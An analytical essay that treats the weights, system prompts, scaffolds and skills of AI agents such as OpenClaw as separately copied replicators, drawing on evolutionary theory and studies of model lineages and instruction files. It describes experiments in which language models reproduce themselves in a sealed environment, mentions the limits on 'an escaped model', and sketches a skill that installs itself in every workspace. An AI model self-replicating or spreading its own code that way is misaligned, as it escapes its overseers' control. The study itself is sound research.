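# Weights, system prompts, scaffolds and tools as separately copied replicators in one AI agent

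## Replicators, interactors and the four copied parts of an agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It reads files, runs commands and sends messages, and the model chooses each step based on the last one. Whoever deploys an agent assembles it from parts that different people made. A company trains the model. The person setting up the agent writes its standing instructions or takes them from a template. Other programmers supply the software that runs the model and the add-ons that let it act on other programs. Each part exists in many copies, and people copy some versions more than others, partly because of how well the agents containing them perform.

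Biologists use the theory of natural selection to study populations like this. They have long argued over which thing selection has favoured when a body built from many copied parts does well, and the same question applies to agents.

### Two roles in natural selection

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in copying caused by the variants themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) opens with a herd of deer in which some run faster than others. The fast ones escape predators more often and leave more young, which tend to be fast too, so the average speed of the herd rises. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970, and they do not mention DNA. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith explains in *The Replicator in Retrospect* (2000) that inheritance here means only that offspring resemble their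 parents more than they resemble random members of the population, whatever mechanism produces the resemblance.

The zoologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that the unit of selection is the gene, because bodies do not last. A deer dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its combination of genes, but the genes survive as copies. Dawkins called anything that survives in this way a replicator. He later defined the term very broadly, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes. Selection also requires differences between originals to reappear in the copies, as a smudge on a page reappears on the photocopy.

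Stephen Jay Gould objected in 1977 that selection cannot operate on single genes. Predators catch whole deer, and what one gene does for a deer depends on all the others.

The philosopher David Hull pointed out in 1980 that "what is the unit of selection?" is two questions, one about what gets passed on and the other about what survives or fails in the world. He kept the word replicator for a thing that, in the 1988 wording that Godfrey-Smith reproduces, "passes on its structure largely intact". He introduced the word interactor for a thing that "interacts as a cohesive whole with its environment" in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. Dawkins had been talking about replicators and Gould about interactors, so much of their disagreement was about terminology.

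Peppered moths are a simple example of the difference between an interactor and a replicator. They come in a pale form and a dark form. Where industrial soot had blackened the trees, birds found the pale moths more easily, and the dark form became common. Birds eat whole moths, so the moth is the interactor. The gene variant for dark wings becomes more common over the generations, so it is the replicator. Selection favoured both dark moths and the gene for darkness, but the first claim is about which moths survived and the second is about which gene variant spread.

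The size of a replicator depends on how much is copied together. Dawkins accepted that if animals reproduced sexually but their paired chromosomes never exchanged segments, each whole chromosome would be a replicator, and that without sex the entire genome would be one. Hull went further and counted the asexual organism itself as a replicator. Biologists therefore have to look at how copying happens to identify the replicators, and the same is true of agents. If people only copied agents whole, each agent would contain one replicator.

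### The four parts, and one OpenClaw agent taken apart

The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a language model. The system prompt is the standing text the model receives before any task. It specifies what character to adopt, which rules to follow and whom the model is working for. The scaffold is the program code around the model. It runs the model in a loop, manages the text in the model's input, and executes the actions specified in the model's output. Many studies call this code the harness. Tools and skills are add-on modules. A tool lets the agent act on another program, such as a browser or a mail account, and a skill is a packaged file of instructions, often with code, for one kind of job.

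OpenClaw is a good specimen because its users can open the folder and look. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, date its introduction to November 2025, when its name was Clawdbot. It is an open-source framework that people can run on their own machines, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to its own bots, describes an agent's behaviour as the product of a set of plain-text files. (Bau Lab calls those files the "scaffold", a word that elsewhere usually means the program code.) The files sit in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the standard ones:

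| File or folder | What it holds |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, "vibe" and emoji |
| USER.md | The user's preferences, relationships and current projects |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term facts and decisions |
| memory/ | A log file for each day |
| BOOTSTRAP.md | A script for the agent's first run, for deletion afterwards |
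| skills/ | Skills for this workspace |

An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* also includes a separate file called TOOLS.md, which has since become a section of AGENTS.md. TOOLS.md holds notes about local tools and, despite its name, doesn't control which tools the agent can use, so it belongs to the system prompt. The tools themselves come from the OpenClaw program and its plugins.

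The workspace files are only part of the system prompt. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the framework builds a prompt for each run from its own passages, on subjects such as tool use and password handling, and then inserts the workspace files. Some of the system prompt is therefore copied with the scaffold, because everyone who installs a given version of OpenClaw gets those passages, whatever they put in SOUL.md.

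The weights are usually not on the owner's machine. The agent's settings give the model's name, such as openai/gpt-6-astra, and OpenClaw sends requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, to the company that runs the model. OpenClaw can also use a model stored locally, but the settings still refer to it by name.

Even moving an agent to a new computer means copying its parts separately. The owner clones the workspace from a repository and edits the settings to point to it. To keep the old conversations, the owner must also copy a database from another directory.

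Any of the four parts can change while the others stay the same. The owner changes the weights by typing /model and the name of another model. OpenClaw's *Models CLI* notes that the new model can still use the record of the conversation, but recommends starting a fresh session because the new model may have room for less text and may handle prompts and tools differently. The owner can change the persona just as easily, by overwriting SOUL.md or installing a small program that substitutes another persona as each session loads. OpenClaw itself leaves out the persona by default when an agent starts helper agents for part of a job, giving them AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md.

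Replacing the scaffold takes more work, but people do it. OpenClaw's *Agent runtimes* treats the model and the loop that runs it as different layers, so the same Anthropic model can run in OpenClaw's own loop or through Anthropic's command-line program. An owner can also leave OpenClaw and take the text along. Hermes, another agent framework, also loads a file named SOUL.md, and Nous Research's *Context Files* explains that Hermes inserts the file's contents verbatim after scanning and truncating them. The owner adds or deletes skills in a folder.

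Wilson and colleagues used this separability in an experiment that put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, for a week of about 400 sessions each. One agent kept the default configuration, and each of the other twelve differed from it only in SOUL.md, only in the model, or only in AGENTS.md. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across the versions of SOUL.md and from 92 to 216 across models. This doesn't show that SOUL.md generally has more effect than the model, because the researchers chose the personas to be as different as possible and told the one that averaged 9 words to speak rarely. With one agent per configuration, they also couldn't measure how much two identical agents would differ. The results do show that changing a single part can alter what the whole agent does in public.

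### Replicators that do not copy themselves

Weights on a disk do nothing to copy themselves, and neither does a text file. If that disqualified them as replicators, it would disqualify genes too. Lewontin complained in 1991 about biologists who called genes self-replicating, because a complex machinery of proteins makes new genes, using the old ones as models. A virus is an even clearer case, since it relies on the machinery of the cell it infects. In a retrovirus, the sequence is copied from RNA to DNA and back to RNA, each generation gets a newly made coat, and the offspring need not contain any material from the parent strand.

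Godfrey-Smith therefore gives a definition that does not require things to copy themselves. Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X was causally involved in producing Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A photocopy is a replicate of the original page because the page is the reason the copy has those words on it, even though the machine does all the copying. He suggests that "replicatee" would often be a better term than "replicator".

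The definition still excludes many things. Human thumbs, for example, recur in every generation, but a thumb is not a replicator because a change to a parent's thumb does not appear in the child's. The same is true of the prompt that OpenClaw assembles for a session. If a fault garbled that prompt, a later session would assemble a new one from the files, without the garbling. An edit to SOUL.md itself, however, appears in every later session and every clone of the workspace, so SOUL.md is a replicator and the assembled prompt is one of its products.

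Dawkins made a related distinction between germ-line replicators, which can have an endless line of descendants, and dead-end replicators, which cannot. For example, the DNA in a chicken's egg is a germ-line replicator, and the DNA in its wing is a dead-end one. The BOOTSTRAP.md template that ships with OpenClaw is a germ-line replicator because it can be copied into every new workspace, but each of those copies is a dead end because it is due for deletion after the first run.

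Godfrey-Smith is wary of finding replicators in culture. People mostly rebuild a story or a technique from many influences, and he suspects that cultural replicators may be rare, or confined to "unimportant phenomena involving photocopiers". Software, however, copies most agent parts exactly, so weights and prompt files are better candidates than most of culture. Agent parts can also be inherited less exactly, as when someone reads a SOUL.md they admire and writes a new one in the same spirit. No file is copied in that case, and the more influences the writer mixes in, the less sense it makes to call the new file a replicate of the old one. Selection can still operate there under Lewontin's recipe, which requires inheritance to produce resemblance, not exact copies.

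### One interactor, several replicators

An agent, then, is one interactor that carries several replicators. The parts are co-replicators: they share an interactor, but separate processes copy them.

Suppose an agent's answers are too long. Its owner has dealt with the whole agent, and a rambling reply doesn't show whether the weights or SOUL.md caused it. But the owner usually changes only one part. If the owner switches models, the old weights lose a user and SOUL.md stays. If the owner rewrites SOUL.md, the weights stay and the old text is replaced. Either change can be made in an afternoon. When a bird eats a pale moth, by contrast, all the genes in its body are lost together, and only reshuffling over many generations separates the good ones from the bad.

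The parts also differ in who copies them, how often, how accurately, and in response to what. For example, a model company decides which weights to offer to all its customers, while an agent's owner decides whether to reuse that agent's SOUL.md in another.

The parts do not compete directly with one another. Dawkins wrote that a gene's "deadly rivals" are its alleles, the other versions of the gene that could occupy the same place on the chromosome, and that all other genes are just part of its environment, like temperature or food. He doubted that culture had an equivalent of alleles, but agents have something close. A workspace has one SOUL.md, so two personas are rivals for that place, and the model is part of the conditions in which a persona does well or badly. The comparison is weaker for skills because a folder can hold many. Two skills are direct rivals only when they do the same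 job or have the same name, and when names match, OpenClaw gives precedence to the workspace copy. The comparison is weaker still when a model has written the SOUL.md it runs with, because the file could then count as an effect of the weights, as a spider's web is an effect of the spider's genes.

A trait can spread by helping the part that carries it get copied, even if the agent as a whole gains nothing. For example, transposons are stretches of DNA that multiply by getting copied into new places in a genome, and in meiotic drive, a gene variant gets into more than the expected half of the eggs or sperm. Neither has to help the animal survive. An agent's version might be a skill whose instructions include installing the same skill in every workspace the agent helps set up. Copies of it would multiply even if it didn't improve any agent's work, and a developer who judged it by its popularity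 would draw the wrong conclusion. This can happen without a text file having interests. Godfrey-Smith argues that once we know which entities survived and multiplied, and why, there is no further fact about which of them "ultimately" benefited.

A trait that is useful to an agent can also fail to spread because nobody copies the part that contains it. For example, an agent may find a better way to do its job and record it in MEMORY.md, but OpenClaw advises owners to keep the workspace private, so the lesson will probably stay with that agent.

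## How model weights are copied and changed

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but copying the resulting weight files costs almost nothing, so most copies are exact. New versions appear when someone trains the weights further, combines them with other weights, or uses a model's output to train another model.

### Exact copies

A company that runs a model for customers loads the same weights onto many machines. A developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model "open", and everyone who downloads them gets the same numbers. In both cases, each copy inherits all the weights without variation.

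Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model reproducing only by copying its own file replicates but does not evolve. Evolution needs variation, and a perfect copy adds none. If half of ten thousand machines with identical weights fail, the rest still hold the same weights.

One model can still spread at another's expense when both are copied exactly. Suppose half of all agents run model A and half run model B, and the ratio of A to B grows by 20% each month because agents with A do better. After a year the ratio is 1.2¹², or about 9 to 1. This is selection, and exact copying helps by preserving the difference between A and B. But selection ends when A has replaced B, because exact copying never produces a new model.

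### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

A model C has to come from somewhere else. Besides training from scratch, developers have three main ways to make one from existing models:

| Method | What the new weights inherit | Where the differences come from | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Every number | There are none | Copying a file |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's numbers, as a starting point | New training data and settings | A training run, far cheaper than starting from scratch |
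| Merging | Numbers from two or more parents | The choice of parents and proportions | Very little computing |
| Distillation | Part of the parent's behaviour | Gaps in the parent's output and in the child's learning | Generating the output and training a model on it |

To fine-tune a model, a developer continues its training on new data, such as medical questions or examples of good code. The developer chooses this data for a purpose, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful. Some developers instead train an adapter, a small extra set of numbers that works alongside the original model's unchanged weights. Others only quantize the model, rounding its numbers so that it fits on cheaper hardware.

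The simplest merge is a weighted average. If two models have the same structure, each number in the child is

w(child) = α · w(A) + (1 − α) · w(B)

where α is a proportion that the developer picks, such as 0.5 or 0.25. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people can do this on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and choosing the proportions may be all the skill it takes. Merging doesn't have to involve averaging, though. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes merges that stack layers from one model on layers from another, with no further training. The parents were a base model and the version of it that its developer had trained to behave as an assistant.

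In distillation, a developer trains one model (the child) to imitate the output of another (the parent). The child can have a different size and structure, so its weights need not correspond to the parent's. Distillation passes some of the parent's behaviour to the child, but the child's weights are not a copy of the parent's. It can also work without access to the parent's weights, since the parent's output may be enough.

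### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public collection of models, and a model's page there can name the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and linked them into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen children, five were fine-tuned and the rest quantized, and only two had children of their own. Some models in the collection are nearly 40 generations below their first ancestor.

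Laufer and colleagues then measured family resemblance by comparing models' metadata, which they treated as DNA, rather than weights. Each model's metadata is a short record of its licence, languages, task and other labels. Two models counted as similar if their records used the same terms, with rare terms counting for more. Models from the same family were much more alike than models paired at random.

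Siblings were more alike than parent and child. The individual traits show that siblings tend to differ from their parent in the same direction, which would explain the pattern. If children were copies with random errors, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because a child would differ from its parent by one set of errors and from its sibling by two.

Licences differed between parent and child models in 14.98% of 320,065 cases. For each pair of common licences, the researchers noted which way the change usually went. A single ordering of 20 licences matched 132 of the 140 usual directions. It runs from restrictive and commercial licences towards permissive licences and "copyleft" licences, which require derived works to stay open. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires developers to pass on its terms with any derived model, but children of Gemma-licensed models often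 carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which don't include those terms. Some of these changes may violate the parent's licence.

The list of supported languages also tends to shrink, from many in base models to one or a few, usually including English, in their descendants. Model cards, the documents that describe a model and its risks, were about half as long for child models as for parent models. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

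Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressures from the market and from developers' habits. They may be right, but the trends consist of changes developers made when they created a child model, so they are not evidence of selection among models. Selection would mean that permissively licensed models had more children than restrictively licensed ones, and licences could drift just as far if every model had the same number. Shared fine-tuning software could also produce some of the pattern. If it writes a short card each time, siblings will have similar cards even if nobody prefers short ones.

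The records are also incomplete. *modelDNA* (2026) reports 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026, and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models have no documented parent. Uploaders don't have to name a parent, and Hugging Face does not check whether a named parent is correct.

Better evidence that weights are inherited comes from the weights themselves. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method for working out which of two related models is the ancestor by comparing their weights with those of other models in the family. After the researchers rounded the weights of every model in three families to 8-bit precision, the method still found the original model in each family and the right direction for all 37 parent–child links, using all the available comparisons. It also usually placed a merged model below its parents' shared ancestor, but it couldn't identify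 the parents. *modelDNA* partly addresses this by estimating the proportions in a merge from samples of the weights.

Merged models have more than one parent, which complicates the family trees. Laufer and colleagues compared merging to sexual reproduction and left merges out of their resemblance study. They found merges far rarer than other kinds of derived model, whereas *Model Merging* reports that merges make up roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores. Both can be true because the leaderboard is not a random sample of models. Merging may raise scores, or people may submit many merges because merging takes little compute.

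### Models that reproduce without a developer

On Hugging Face, people decide which models to copy and what to change. Hintze tested what happens when models reproduce inside a sealed software environment where nobody chooses the changes. The environment runs programs and collects text from models, but never inspects or edits what the models pass on.

In one set of experiments, the models passed on a genome, which was a short Python program. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first one. Running the program built a new language model and trained it to output the program's own text. The new model was then prompted with "Let there be life!", and its output became the genome of the next generation. Because language models choose their output partly by chance, the text sometimes contained errors, which were the mutations. The genome was the replicator, and the weights were its product, trained from scratch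 in each generation.

The simplest working genome was a 1,791-byte Python program that trained a model with about 1.2 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Hintze followed it for three generations, taking 20 offspring from each. Between 14 and 15 of every 20 were exact copies, and the rest could not reproduce, because almost any change to a program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, which Python ignores. One mutant with a misprint in a comment passed it to all 20 of its offspring, and one of those passed it to all 20 of its own, which showed that harmless mutations could be inherited.

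To see whether selection could improve copying, Hintze needed a genome that copied itself badly. The new one kept its training settings in 48 comment lines, so that an error would change a setting without breaking the program, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 then competed under a fixed budget of computing. The number of offspring each model could have was

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

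where B is the budget, C is the cost of training the model and R is the cost of producing one offspring. With B at 40 trillion operations, C at 15.6 trillion and R at 1 trillion, the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 at random, so a model could gain ground by training cheaply or by copying accurately.

Exact copying rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. The population nearly failed in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce. Two mutations account for the recovery, one that made the model wider and one that made it learn faster. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings at once. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

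The outcome depended heavily on how Hintze measured success. In an earlier run, he chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also gave genomes extra material to carry and followed single lines of descent. One genome contained a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. When Hintze selected for game score, the controller went from 47.5% correct to perfect in 107 steps, helped by code that varied only the controller. Another genome carried a short story that had no effect on selection. Over 300 steps, the story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282.

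A second design passed on the weights instead of the text. The weights produced a program, and the program copied the weights with small random changes. It also contained a controller for the block game, and models with better scores had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Accuracy began at 50% and stalled at an average of 57 to 60% among the models that still worked.

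At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out. Code for copying took up 1,430 of the program's 2,030 bytes, so most changes that had any effect damaged the copying. Twelve populations survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a mutation had put a comment mark in the middle of the line that altered the weights, so Python ignored the rest of the line and the program made exact copies. These models took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. Hintze then prevented exact copies from reproducing, and all 80 populations in that test died out.

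These results fit Hintze's argument that selection tends to favour exact copying, even though exact copying ends evolution. The extinctions are less relevant to deployed agents. Hintze's weights had to produce their own copying program, so a bad mutation could stop them reproducing. A deployed agent's weights are copied by ordinary file software, which copies bad weights as reliably as good ones. Hintze's mutations were also random, whereas developers choose the data for fine-tuning and can discard a result that doesn't work.

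The last experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. With 0.6 billion parameters, it is small by current standards, but its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Hintze fine-tuned it to output a genome containing code for a form of distillation. The code collected text from the parent model and trained a child model, starting from random weights, to match the parent's predictions. At intervals, it also trained the child on the genome itself.

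The child learned the genome much sooner than anything else. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it produced worked and many were exact. The parent's knowledge transferred much less well. After two billion tokens, the child had about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven standard tests. It did worst on text unlike what the parent writes unprompted, and it was more likely to keep the facts its parent was most confident about. Hintze's best estimate is that this share would level off at about 41%, though a straight line fits the measurements equally well.

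That one child took about two days on a rented H200, a data-centre processor, or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. With five times as much text, one child would take between 10 and 16 days, and making 100 of them on a single consumer card would take about four and a half years. These times would limit an amateur or an escaped model, but not distillation in general, because a company has far more computing power and can add other training data. Qwen's developers, for example, distilled the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B from larger models.

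Hintze's models in the other experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters and learned little beyond their own genomes. They are enough to show that a language model can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and that selection can improve one part of a genome while other parts decay, but not how fast large models would evolve. The rise to 92% also comes from a single population. No single model could yet do the whole job. Five of the nine leading models that Hintze tried wrote a working genome, but the smallest model of any kind to do so had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the one Hintze had the resources to copy by teaching.

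Hintze didn't test a model that copies its weights exactly and then fine-tunes the copy on text that it also inherits and varies. Developers on Hugging Face already do most of this by hand. Copying the file preserves what the parent model learned in training, and fine-tuning adds variation.

### Open weights, closed weights and retirement

Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 both came out in July 2023. Meta published Llama 2's weights, and *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* still built new models from them in 2026. Anthropic kept Claude 2's weights private and retired the model in July 2025, and requests for it now fail.

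Anyone with a copy of open weights can keep using them, change them and, where the licence allows, pass them on. Only the vendor can copy closed weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's deprecation page and Google's *model versions* give the dates when closed models stop being available:

| Model | Release date or date in its name | Retirement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
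| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 15 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 months |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months |

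Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. OpenAI promises six months for its general models, although it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o. An agent's owner has that long to move it to another model, and a scaffold tuned to the old weights may work less well with the new ones.

Google sometimes replaces the weights behind a model name that still works. According to its changelog, it released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on October 8. An agent with gemini-3.7-flash in its settings has run on different weights since then, even if its owner changed nothing. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists a similar change for December 15, when requests for Gemini 4 Argon, by then available for nine weeks, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon.

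A vendor can remove a closed model from every agent at once by retiring it, even from agents in which it was doing well. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. The success of agents may still affect that decision, but only through total demand, since a vendor has less reason to keep running a model that few people use. Retirement need not destroy the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving them and hopes to make past models available again, so a retired Claude model has stopped spreading but could be copied in future.

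Customers can sometimes add variation to closed weights by paying to fine-tune them, but they can't take the new weights elsewhere or give them to anyone else, however well an agent performs with them. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from, and from January 6, 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new jobs on its self-service fine-tuning platform.

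## How system prompts and scaffolds are copied and changed

An owner who can't take a vendor's weights elsewhere can still take the rest of the agent, because the rest is small. *Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, 2026) estimates that the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 KB. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, or 20 million times as much.

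The scaffold is easy to get as well. In March 2026, anyone could download OpenClaw from its own repository or from one of about 51,000 forks, which are copies of the repository that other people control. To make a second agent with the same persona, someone needs the 50 KB of files, an installation of OpenClaw and access to a model. People can therefore copy an agent's identity files many times without copying the weights.

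### How prompt text gets copied

Many prompts start as templates, such as OpenClaw's standard workspace files. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) modelled its agent's SOUL.md on OpenClaw's. The modelled version includes an instruction to read and update the workspace files, but its last line is an instruction not to modify SOUL.md.

Coding agents load similar files from whatever project they are working on. The most common are AGENTS.md, which works with many agents, and CLAUDE.md, which is for Anthropic's Claude Code. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories on GitHub and found one or both files in 6,006. In 15.8% of these, the text showed signs of /init, a command that has an agent draft the file. Claude Code's /init copies the same opening line into each file, and the /init command in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,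 copies the same set of headings. The model writes the rest of the file.

Other programs also write into these files. The development server for Next.js, a framework for building websites, inserts a warning that Next.js may have changed since the model's training. Zarzycki found this warning in 44 repositories. It spreads because people use Next.js, whether or not the warning helps their agents.

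Copying between unrelated projects seems to be rare. Only 3.4% of the repositories shared a whole paragraph with the files of at least two other owners, and 1.0% had a near-duplicate of another owner's file. These figures miss paraphrases, but low figures are unsurprising because one project's build commands are useless to another. But anyone who clones or forks a whole project also copies its instruction file. A popular library's AGENTS.md may exist in thousands of copies because people want the library, even if the file's advice to agents is bad.

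Forking a scaffold also copies the prompt inside it. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of which outsiders had extracted or reconstructed. RooCode is a fork of Cline, an open-source coding agent, and 54% of the five-word sequences in RooCode's prompt also appeared in Cline's. Tencent's CodeBuddy shared 50% of its sequences with Cline, and its sentence introducing the agent matched Cline's except for the name.

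Prompts can also be alike without copying. The prompts of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI were close in meaning, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical, but shared almost no five-word sequences. Prompts for the same job need similar instructions, just as sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both swim fast. By Godfrey-Smith's definition, neither prompt is a replicate of the other unless one helped cause the resemblance, and we can't tell that from the wording alone.

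Anyone can copy a published prompt, but it may be incomplete. Anthropic publishes prompts for its chat apps, though its *System prompts* notes that for current models the published text is one version of the core prompt, used in some chats. Patsakis and colleagues compared published and leaked prompts for five Claude models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the leaked text was about tools. If the leaks are accurate, anyone reusing a published prompt gets about 15% of the full text.

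People also copy prompts by pasting them. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) reports duplicate prompts in 22 of the 92 repositories it covers, some of which exist only to collect prompts for reuse. Pasted text carries no record of its origin unless someone adds one, so its ancestry is harder to trace than a fork's.

### How people and models edit prompts

A vendor can revise a prompt without changing the weights. On November 19, 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two already released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The passage, quoted in Willison (2025), also appeared in the prompt for the new Claude Opus 4.5. Under this passage, Claude can insist on kindness from needlessly rude users and need not apologise to them. The same text was therefore copied into three prompts, each used with different weights. These updates apply only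 to Anthropic's own apps, not to its API, so an OpenClaw agent running on Sonnet 4.5 kept whatever prompt it had.

Such edits can be large. Patsakis and colleagues compared twelve dated versions of the published prompt for Anthropic's Sonnet models and counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one version to the next. Some of those changes came with a new model, so the average doesn't show how much the prompt is revised while the weights stay the same.

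Developers revise their instruction files in much smaller steps. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 files in 1,925 repositories. Developers had changed 67.0% of the Claude Code files, 59.8% of the GitHub Copilot files and 59.4% of the Codex files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The median gap between commits was about a day for Claude Code and Codex and three days for Copilot. A typical commit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, and the median deletion was under 15 words for all three agents.

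Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found that half of the 155 AGENTS.md files in their sample had never been changed. By October 2026, Zarzycki found more than one commit for 80.0% of AGENTS.md files in popular repositories. The first study's data came from soon after the format appeared, which may explain the difference.

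Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read 100 commits and found that those that reworded an existing instruction came a median of 54.5 hours after the previous change. They conclude that developers mostly extend and correct the files as new needs come up in the project. The long gaps fit this conclusion, because a developer who was testing instructions and correcting the ones that failed would probably make several changes in one sitting. If the conclusion is right, an instruction is often in the file because of what the project needed at the time, and nobody may have checked whether it helps the agent.

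Developers also correct some errors far more reliably than others. Ghimire and Damian's *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) compared instruction files with the code they describe. When moving code made a file path out of date, developers fixed the path in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. Of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already violated 33 when they were written, and nearly all of those violations remained.

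Models make some of the edits. Zarzycki found a coding agent's signature on 24.5% of 106,279 commits that touched instruction files. Some of these agents were presumably editing their own instructions. A signature shows that an agent took part in a commit but not which words it wrote, and some agents leave no signature.

Copies within a single project can come to differ when developers edit one and forget to update the other. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files kept them in several formats. Of the 386 pairs of matching sections they compared, 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, AGENTS.md specifies one program for checking the format of JavaScript code and CLAUDE.md specifies another, so two agents working on the same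 code could follow different rules. Many developers avoid the problem by keeping the instructions in one file and making the other point to it. Of the 2,388 repositories in Zarzycki's census with both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, only 598 kept separate content in each.

### Why instruction files keep growing

Instruction files grow through small additions and few deletions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its lifetime, so a file that began with 12 would end with about 39. Commits that removed at least three quarters of a file accounted for 67.2% of the lost instructions, and afterwards the files grew back faster than before.

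Outside these rewrites, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they wrote it. Removing an instruction without knowing its purpose is risky, and testing whether it is safe to remove is hard because two instructions may do the same job. In that case, a test that removes only one of them shows no failure, even though removing both would cause one. A complete check would require testing every subset of the instructions, and the number of subsets doubles with each instruction added.

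The model behind this explanation is short. The chance that a commit deletes an instruction of age *a* is roughly

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) · s(a)

where ρ(a) is the chance that someone can still recover the reason for it and s(a) is the chance that it is surplus. If ρ shrinks by a constant proportion with every commit, some fraction S of all instructions is never deleted, and the expected size of the file after *t* commits is about

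A · S · t

where A is the number of instructions that each commit adds. Chakrabarti's estimates put the half-life of a reason at 3.1 commits and S at 74.5%. If every commit added 10 instructions, the file would have about 745 after 100 commits, unless someone rewrote it.

Selection could also make deletion rarer as instructions age, because developers might remove the bad ones early and keep the good ones. Chakrabarti tested a standard statistical model of that process, and it fitted worse than a model in which age made no difference. Developers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as expected if people were more willing to delete an instruction when they remembered why it was added. This evidence is indirect, but it means that an instruction's long survival is a poor sign of its usefulness.

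An experiment by Chakrabarti supports the same explanation. Models maintained prompts for tasks with hidden requirements, adding or removing instructions after seeing what failed. Some could attach a comment to each instruction explaining why it was there, but the model doing the task never saw the comments. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had 211% more instructions than the reference prompt, while prompts with comments had 1.4% more. Both kinds met 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra instructions brought no benefit.

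An instruction can also outlast the weights that made it necessary. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded the mistakes that agents made in one personal repository and the rules and automatic checks added in response, then replayed five of the mistakes on Claude Sonnet 5.5 with and without the fix. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the mistake did not recur even without the fix. The study used only three runs per condition in one repository, so it shows that obsolete fixes exist but not how common they are.

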